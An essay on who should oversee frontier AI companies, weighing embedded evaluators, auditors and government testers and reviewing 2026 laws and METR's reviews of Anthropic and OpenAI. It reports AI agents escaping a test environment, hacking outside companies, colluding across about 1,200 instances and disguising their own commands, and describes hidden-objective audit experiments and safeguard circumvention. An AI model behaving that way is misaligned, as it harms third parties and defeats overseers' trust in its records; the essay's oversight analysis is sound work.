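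GAO and the NAO audit public spending, but an AI company spends its investors' money, and its accounts show very little of what worries outsiders. It could pass a financial audit and still train a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Its overseer has to judge risks that mostly haven't turned into harm yet, and experts don't agree on how to measure them.

An auditor of government accounts can compare spending with what the legislature approved. AI companies largely write their own standard, a "frontier AI framework" that sets out which dangers they test for and how they will respond to them. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, but a company that promised little would pass easily. Someone also has to judge whether the framework is good enough, which is closer to a performance audit and much harder.

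When a company's actions endanger other people, its board and shareholders are a poor substitute for the legislature that an agency answers to. Suppose a company worth $500 billion would earn $10 billion by releasing a model, but the release carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $2 trillion of damage. The shareholders can lose no more than the $500 billion, so their expected loss is $5 billion and the release looks worthwhile to them. The expected damage to everyone is $20 billion, twice what the company would earn. A board could therefore serve its shareholders faithfully and still take such a risk.

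AI companies also have better reasons for secrecy than most departments. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, has more or less stolen the model, and every auditor with access to them is another possible leak. A company can therefore have an honest reason to keep an auditor out, but it can also use that reason as an excuse when it has something to hide.

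Much of what an overseer would want to see happens before a product is released. Companies use their newest models in their own research, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that this internal use produces none of the usual warning signs, such as user complaints or press reports. The paper examines a federal bill that would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but the officials would first have to know which company to ask. GAO similarly has difficulty requesting a record when nobody has told it that the record exists.

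### Five possible overseers

The proposals fall into five arrangements. The table describes each in its usual form, and some laws mix them.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it sees | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company, with the board's backing | The company | Potentially everything, including unreleased models | The board |
| Embedded evaluators | The government approves an outside organisation | Unsettled | Internal messages, logs and staff, continuously | The government |
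| Government testers | The executive branch | Taxpayers | Mainly models that companies make available | Ministers or department heads |
| Hired auditors, including licensed private verifiers | The company, sometimes from a state-approved list | The company | Records, systems and staff, on request | The company, and under some laws a regulator and the public |
| A congressional technical team | Congress | Congress | Models used in government, with whatever access a statute gives | Congress, and the public where possible |

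To compare them, suppose a company's framework requires a safety test before employees may use a new model in their own work. A manager trying to catch up with a competitor skips the test, and 300 researchers use the model for two weeks. Nothing goes wrong, and nobody outside the company notices.

### Internal audit for the board

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first arrangement would work. A chief audit executive draws up a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it. The auditors then test the controls on those risks and report to the board. In the example, an auditor could compare the list of models in use with the test records and see that one test was missing.

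The paper distinguishes three levels at which such auditors could work. Model-level audits check whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and whether safeguards hold up. They provide the most direct evidence of danger, but their findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. System-level audits cover matters such as who can access the weights and whether monitoring catches misuse. Governance-level audits cover who may approve a release and who can overrule a safety decision. These audits cost the least, and their findings stay valid the longest because companies change these procedures less often than their models.

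The skipped test is a failure of governance that testing the model would not reveal. Companies commission evaluations of particular models and obtain security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders check company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

The main argument for an internal auditor is access. She already works under the company's security rules, so showing her sensitive material adds less risk than showing it to an outsider. The company can bring in outside specialists for particular jobs and let them see only what they need, perhaps in a secure room that no data can leave. She can also work at the company's pace. Major model releases come roughly 110 days apart, according to the paper, so an auditor who came once a year would find about three new models each time.

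But everything she finds goes to the board, whose interests differ from the public's. The paper also cites a worry that genuine independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-run companies. British departments have a similar arrangement, but the NAO also checks them from outside. An AI company that relied on internal audit alone would have no such outside check, and the public might never learn about the skipped test.

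The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring this arrangement. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can use their own staff or outsiders for this work.

### Evaluators inside the company by government order

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 that the US government should put outside experts inside AI companies. The experts would come from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and would also investigate incidents. A few would be in the company at any time, reading its internal messages and logs, eating in its cafeteria and asking executives for meetings. In the example, an evaluator might see a researcher mention the untested model in a group chat on the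 first day.

He would watch the company rather than individual models, because many of the most serious risks come from decisions about how to train a model, which are made long before its release. An evaluator who starts work after the model is finished is too late to affect those decisions.

Leicht gives several reasons for using outside organisations instead of officials. The government lacks the staff, while these organisations have the skills and can hire quickly. Several departments are also competing to control AI policy, and a team in one of them could lose its role if another won. Company staff already know the evaluators and talk to them, but a group chat might go quiet if a government agent joined it. He also considers this much access too intrusive for the government to have directly, and sees the outside organisation as a way to separate officials from private companies.

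Leicht acknowledges that the familiarity that gets people talking also makes capture more likely. He answers that the problem is worse today, while companies can choose whether to have evaluators at all. A company can't throw out an evaluator who has a government mandate, so she can risk annoying it. This argument is persuasive about deliberate leniency, but less so about an evaluator who has come to share the company's outlook, and Leicht calls the long-run problem open. He suggests rotating evaluators and having more organisations that can do the work. METR currently comes closest to being able to do all of the work.

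The mandate might be fragile. Leicht would prefer a law, but he doubts that Congress will pass one in time, so he proposes that the White House tell companies what it wants. They would probably comply, because they fear what an administration could do to them. He admits that governing this way is objectionable. It would also leave the evaluators with less protection than inspectors general had in January 2025, since a President who disliked a report could withdraw his support without dismissing anyone or breaking any law.

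### How bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors work

Banking and nuclear power have had embedded overseers for decades, though those overseers are public officials. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its resident inspectors offices at the power plants they watch, and Kwon and Casper note that the inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of the same size at five AI companies would require 75 to 100 people in all.

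Bank supervisors spend much of their time reading regular reports from the bank, some of them daily. They meet often with staff from the board down, and occasionally examine one subject in depth. Mostly they judge whether the bank manages its risks well, and they look at individual loans or trades when something seems wrong. They can also demand changes, whereas an evaluator of the kind Leicht describes could only report to the government, which would then have to act.

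Constant access matters more than physical presence. One American bank regulator keeps staff permanently in large banks' offices, while British regulators mostly don't. AI oversight would probably resemble bank oversight, because an evaluator with a company account can read logs from anywhere. Work on the weights is an exception, because doing it on the company's premises is safer than sending a copy elsewhere.

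Regulators have developed several protections against collusion and capture:

- moving supervisors to a different firm every few years
- a waiting period before a supervisor may take a job with a firm she has overseen
- doing more of the work away from the firm's offices
- examining the same question at several firms at once
- having other supervisors or a second agency review the work

Some of these would be hard to apply to AI. So few companies work at the frontier that an evaluator who moved every few years would soon have worked with most of them. She would also have to learn a new company's systems with each move. A waiting period of several years might put off the best candidates, who can earn far more at the companies.

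Asking several firms the same question works better for AI. An evaluation team could ask five companies in the same month how they decide whether a model is safe for their own staff to use. If four could produce test records and the fifth couldn't, even an evaluator who liked the fifth company would find it hard to overlook the missing records.

Continuous supervision did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. Critics blamed supervisors for studying each bank separately and missing the dangers from the links between them. Regulators responded by comparing banks with each other more and by using stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope if others failed.

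### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute are teams of government specialists who test AI models. Both are part of the executive, CAISI in the Commerce Department and the British institute in the science ministry. The Commerce Secretary created CAISI without a statute, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a Secretary could presumably close it without asking Congress.

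*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, makes a good case for such teams. It compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where an accident could badly hurt outsiders and where the auditor had to handle sensitive information. By that logic, public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that look inside a model. Private auditors could handle most governance and security audits under public oversight.

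Government testers can hold security clearances and don't need a company's repeat business. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff. Their study also describes who audits each industry without measuring how well the auditing works, so it can't show that the industries chose the right auditors.

Testers who see only the model would miss the skipped test. The company could run the test late, hand over a model that passes, and never mention that its researchers had used the model for two weeks before testing it.

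Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, raise a different objection. They are concerned about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to quietly favour a particular person or institution. A model that officials use to draft memos could rank one side's options first, and one that analyses intelligence could overlook evidence against whoever it favours.

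An executive-branch tester has strong reason to look for a model that is loyal to its developer or to a foreign government, but much less reason to look for one that is loyal to the President or another executive official. The executive also has the means to get such a model, because it awards contracts to AI companies, controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company might build one without being ordered to if it expected favours in return.

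Dillingham and colleagues argue from incentives and don't claim that this has happened. The treatment of inspectors general since 2025 lends their argument some support. The argument doesn't apply to CAISI's tests for help with weapons or hacking, since a President has good reason to want accurate results from those.

### Auditors whom the company hires

AI companies could also hire their own auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts. In one version, the state licenses "independent verification organisations", and companies choose among them.

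Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, base their case on incidents that companies disclosed that summer. OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. The public knows about these incidents mainly because the companies chose to disclose them. Licensed verifiers would give the public another source of information, and a market for their services would draw experts out of the AI companies. Freedman is not neutral, since he runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, but the point about disclosure still holds.

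Daniel King, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the flexibility of licensed verifiers. The law doesn't have to set technical standards that may soon be out of date, because the verifiers can revise their own methods.

The weakness is that companies pick and pay their own verifiers. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. A verifier who reports the skipped test may lose next year's contract to one who calls it a minor lapse. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors, and the threat of losing a licence did not keep those auditors honest.

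LawAI would instead make AI companies buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to look closely. This would work best for harms that an insurer could afford to pay for. If a policy covers $1 billion, the insurer loses no more in a disaster that does $50 billion of damage than in one that does $1 billion, so it has little reason to care which of the two happens.

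Freedman and Hadfield see insurance as coming later, because insurers currently have no trusted assessments to base a price on. The two proposals would fit together if the insurer chose the verifier, because the verifier would then work for someone who loses money when the report is wrong.

Customers could have a similar effect. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs an institute that promotes AI audits, expects that large businesses may demand audits before they buy a model. But a bank buying a customer-service model mostly wants to know that it works and is safe to use, and has less reason to care what the developer's researchers did with a different model.

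### A technical team for Congress

Dillingham and colleagues propose that Congress have its own team to test both the models used in government and the commercial models most offices rely on. Congress could put the team in an existing agency such as GAO or revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science until 1995. The team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

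Of the five arrangements, this one is the most like GAO. Its advantage is that the team would answer to neither the companies nor the President, so it could look for a model loyal to either. Under *Bowsher*, the team could test and report, but it couldn't order a company to withdraw a model.

Access is a difficulty here too. In one experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. A congressional team would therefore need a statute giving it access to the weights and a safe place to study them. Until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues suggest that independent researchers test the publicly available models. That would set a useful precedent, but those researchers could only question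 the models, as the team that failed did.

A majority from the President's party might also be reluctant to fund a search for models that favoured him. Since the proposal covers models used in government, the team would be unlikely to learn of a skipped test on a model that had never left the company.

### What the laws and bills require

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
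| California SB 53 | In force | No independent auditor; companies report to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | A state office inside the financial regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | An auditor whom the company retains |
| California SB 813 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | State-approved private verifiers, whose use is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Before a House committee | A retained auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier |

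California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. The California Governor's Office (2025) lists its main tools as incident reports to the state's emergency services office, whistleblower protections, and fines that the Attorney General can seek. Companies also send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of models, but Kwon and Casper note that the state doesn't receive the underlying test data.

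Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the act's duties, but the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, does not require one. The final version gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

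That office answers to the state's financial regulator, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. Companies must also help pay the regulator's costs of handling their disclosure statements, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This charge gives a company much less influence than a fee it negotiates with its own auditor. New York thus has the beginnings of a supervisor like those that oversee banks, but without inspectors inside the companies.

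Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must retain an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. According to Wilson Sonsini, the company must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the company must publish a summary within 30 days.

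The ban on financial interests keeps an auditor from owning the company's shares, but she may still want the company to hire her again next year. Illinois may get more from its whistleblower rules. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates and send their directors quarterly summaries. One of the 300 researchers could use the channel to report the skipped test, and the law also gives employees a state hotline outside the company.

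California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, provides for state-approved verifiers but doesn't require anyone to use them. The statute lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, provided the amount doesn't depend on the result (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier version would have created a state commission on AI safety. The software industry group BSA welcomed the August amendments that removed it. A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

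A company might hire a verifier voluntarily because, if someone sues over harm from its AI, courts can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Careful companies will probably find that worth paying for, but the companies that most need an audit are the least likely to hire a verifier.

The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

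The verifier would have a right to access records, staff and systems on request. At least every six months, it would have to report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. This would be an advantage over an inspector general, whose agency head reads the report before Congress does. If the verifier found an imminent danger of catastrophe, the Commerce Secretary would have to be told within 72 hours and could order the company to stop using the model.

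A company that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company at the bill's spending threshold spends about $9 million a day on AI, so the fine would be noticeable but affordable. Either the U.S. Attorney General or state attorneys general could sue for the fine. The states' power to sue matters because the President can dismiss the U.S. Attorney General but not the state ones.

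The company would still choose its verifier, but the FRONTIER Act goes further than Gujarat's old rules. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to test a verifier's findings. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives verifiers a reason to report problems, and perhaps to over-report them. But the bill would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they would lose less by being wrong. Congress could remove much of the remaining conflict of interest by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on the companies.

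Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, so the verifiers would have some of the same reasons as CAISI not to look for models loyal to the executive. The bill defines catastrophic risk as dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, which would probably not include a model that quietly slanted officials' memos. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity.

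GAO would also report to Congress every year on the market for verifiers and on how independent they are from the AI industry. An office of Congress would then be checking private overseers who work inside companies, much as external auditors check internal ones under the Lima Declaration. But the bill gives unredacted assessments to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General on request, and doesn't mention access for GAO. GAO would probably have to ask the Commerce Department for them, and one agency in that department has already challenged GAO's authority to audit.

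## What outside reviews of AI companies show about access and independence

Most of the laws and bills that would create overseers for AI companies have not yet taken effect, but several companies have already agreed to outside reviews. The non-profit METR has done many of these.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report on whether its models might sabotage work they were given. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot assessed the risk inside those companies from AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. METR noted that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

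Some of these reviews were blunt. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much more material to review.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

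METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If models help build their successors, a company could improve its models faster than outsiders can assess them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The reviewers held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount, AI use and test scores, including the scores of unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

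METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. After October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before.

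That figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October.

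In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result. METR also had internal data, so it did not have to rely on staff's beliefs about themselves. It might have reached a very different answer from interviews alone.

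METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but METR wrote that they still have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

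Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, because any competitor could use an account of which research methods work best, and a faster race is one of METR's concerns. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and an outside reader couldn't tell the difference.

### The public and private versions of a risk report

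METR's access proved most useful in a smaller piece of work, which it published the same day. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

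METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. It judged that the public wording understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

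A measurement of 1.97 is hardly different from 2, but the wording matters because people read "not yet" as a statement that a line has not been crossed. METR found the problem because it could compare the public report with a more doubtful version. Testing the models could not have revealed it, and readers of the public report had no reason to suspect that another version existed.

Anthropic also allowed the finding to be published. It had the right to redact any non-public information, which presumably included the private wording, so it could have tried to keep that wording secret. But the correction came out more than two months after the report it corrected, which is a long time in an industry that releases new models so often.

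### A parliamentary committee asks for the evidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on research acceleration. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) says he gave the company a week to supply it or justify the redactions.

Anthropic refused to release the missing passages. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from the company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026) repeated that the passages were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

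In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument. GAO and the NAO routinely handle confidential records, and legislatures have long read material they may not publish. Anthropic could fairly answer that each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and that MPs are not bound by the contracts its evaluators sign. But Anthropic had already chosen some outsiders to trust with the evidence.

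The exchange also shows how much METR differs from a legislature-attached audit office. The Comptroller and Auditor General works for the Commons, while METR works for the general public, which has no committee to question witnesses and no right to METR's files. A Commons committee can formally call for papers, but it has little power to punish a private company that declines to send them.

### Six days at OpenAI

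In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, review what the agents had done.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

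OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company asked them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent.

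Each return visit fixed a weakness in the previous one, which is a good argument for continuous access. But the outside reviewers needed an invitation each time, whereas an inspector general who found a gap in the files could usually go back the next morning without asking.

OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, limiting it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not assess whether OpenAI should have prevented it or whether its remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation would cover causes and remedies and might take weeks or months.

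Even within that scope, the transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in roughly 7 percent of those the investigators evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their own commands, though only on a small scale. Laws on access to records rest on the assumption that the records are roughly accurate, but an overseer at an AI company may have to check whether the models under examination have altered them.

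Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the review. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, down from more than 100 in the private report, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators say there were no other important redactions that they could not describe. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on the draft.

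Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, and nothing suggests that they hid a finding.

METR took no payment for the work. The pressure to soften its wording came from the investigators' hope of being invited again, and a company can offer or withhold an invitation without spending anything. Their motive was partly public-spirited, since everyone would be worse off if the industry stopped inviting reviewers. That makes the pressure harder to resist, because softening a sentence can seem responsible. The investigators deserve credit for admitting the pressure, which an overseer who had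 drifted further towards the company's outlook would probably not have noticed.

### Tests before release

Government testers have usually examined the model rather than the company. In November 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and its American counterpart published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave them access to the model for a limited period before its release. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and whether its safeguards stopped it from answering dangerous questions. Both institutes could routinely get around the safeguards they tested.

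The arrangement is still in place, though the model is long obsolete. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer about Anthropic, a Foreign Office minister told an MP on 3 December that the institute "maintains strong relationships with frontier AI developers" and continues to test the most capable models before deployment. METR described its position in nearly the same words. A government institute doesn't need a company's money, but if it has no legal right to access a model, it depends on the company's willingness to provide it.

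METR also tests models before release, with less control over the result. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and could see its written reasoning. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary appeared in Anthropic's own document about the model.

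METR saw far more of Anthropic that autumn than the two institutes did, but it had to leave out most of its best evidence, while the institutes could publish an unflattering result together with the reason for it. With so few cases, this may be a coincidence. But it makes sense that more access would come with less freedom to publish, because a company can show an outsider its most valuable secrets only if it has some assurance that they will stay secret.

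### The search for a planted goal

None of these reviews can show what the overseer missed, because nobody knows what there was to find. An experiment can show this because the researchers plant the problem to be found. Dillingham and colleagues use one such experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, to argue that Congress's testers would need a model's weights.

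The researchers started from the way companies train models to give good answers. Another model, called a reward model, scores each answer, and training pushes the first model towards high-scoring answers. If the reward model has a quirk, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, the first model may learn to add chocolate to every recipe.

The researchers created the hidden goal in two steps. They first trained a model on invented documents that described a long list of such quirks, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other quirks on the list, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently picked up the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

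Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden goal. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data, tested the model with unusual prompts and used tools that translate its internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only ask the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the goal.

The result fits the case for deep access, but it is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with limited access. The training data also contained documents describing the quirks, so a team that searched the data well could find the explanation there. Someone who secretly made a model loyal to himself would have a strong reason to remove such documents before an audit.

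Later work has mostly replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had an agent audit the same model. The agent identified the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling findings from many attempts raised this to 42 percent.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that questioned the model in many different ways. Giving auditors the weights therefore guarantees less than the first experiment suggests, though human experts may use the internal tools better than an AI investigator does.

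### Marking the reviews

The table scores each review on four questions based on the eight principles of the Mexico Declaration: who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer could see, whether the reviewer decided what to publish, and who paid. The scores are judgements, with 1 for an answer that leaves the reviewer independent of the company, 0.5 for a mixed answer, and 0 for one that leaves the matter to the company.

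| Review | Choice of reviewer | Access | Publication | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on research at Anthropic, 2026 | 0: Anthropic let it in | 0.5: internal data and staff, but the company could decline requests | 0.5: METR's conclusions, Anthropic's redactions | 0.5: no fee, but free use of models | 1.5 |
| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | 0: OpenAI let it in | 0.5: full transcripts, within a scope OpenAI set | 0.5: own conclusions, OpenAI's redactions | 0.5: no fee, but about $400,000 in credits | 1.5 |
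| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | 0: Anthropic let it in | 0.5: the model for ten days and the company's answers | 0: Anthropic could edit the text | 0.5: no fee, but free use of the model | 1 |
| UK and US institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 0.5: governments sent their own staff, but Anthropic had to agree | 0.5: the model before release | 1: the institutes' own report | 1: taxpayers | 3 |

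METR's half marks for money may be harsh. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so OpenAI's $400,000 in credits was less than 1 percent of what donors had promised. But donors' money couldn't have bought permission to see the transcripts, which was what METR needed most. The mark of 0 for publication in the Mythos review is also debatable, since METR had to approve the final text.

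The government test scores well above the others, although it would have missed the softened wording in the August risk report and the limits OpenAI put on its investigation. A high score means that the company had little control over the reviewer, not that the reviewer learned much.

All four reviews also took place at companies that agreed to them, so they can't show how common serious problems are. Suppose four of ten companies have serious problems, and three of those four refuse a review. The reviewers examine the other seven and find serious problems at one, or 14 percent, when the true share is 40 percent. Their reports could all be accurate, and the public would still think serious problems were much rarer than they are.

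### Amodei's proposal and access that a company can withdraw

In October Anthropic went further than any arrangement in the table. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access much like an employee's. The team has six members, who use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on risk.

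The new terms give METR more control over what it publishes. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the deal, explains that Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the report on research acceleration, by contrast, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. The difference may be smaller in practice, because one of the agreed categories covers information about how the models are built.

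In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would require frontier companies to accept evaluators inside the company, risk assessments and outside testing. It would also let the government block risky training. White describes Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary steps towards these principles.

One objection to the voluntary steps is that a company can reverse them. METR's team works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices, and the company could cut off access to both in an afternoon. Federal agencies did the same to the inspectors general dismissed in January 2025, who, unlike METR, had a statute to sue under.

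A company can also deliver less than it promised without withdrawing anything. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. OpenAI presents them as meeting a separate commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If he is right on both points, OpenAI has so far kept only the weaker promise, and evaluators have no way to enforce either one.

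Anthropic's record is some evidence against the worry that companies will cut off reviewers who criticise them. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May, and by October METR had more access than before. A company that has advertised its openness also has a reason not to end a critic's access, because journalists and legislators would ask what the critic had found.

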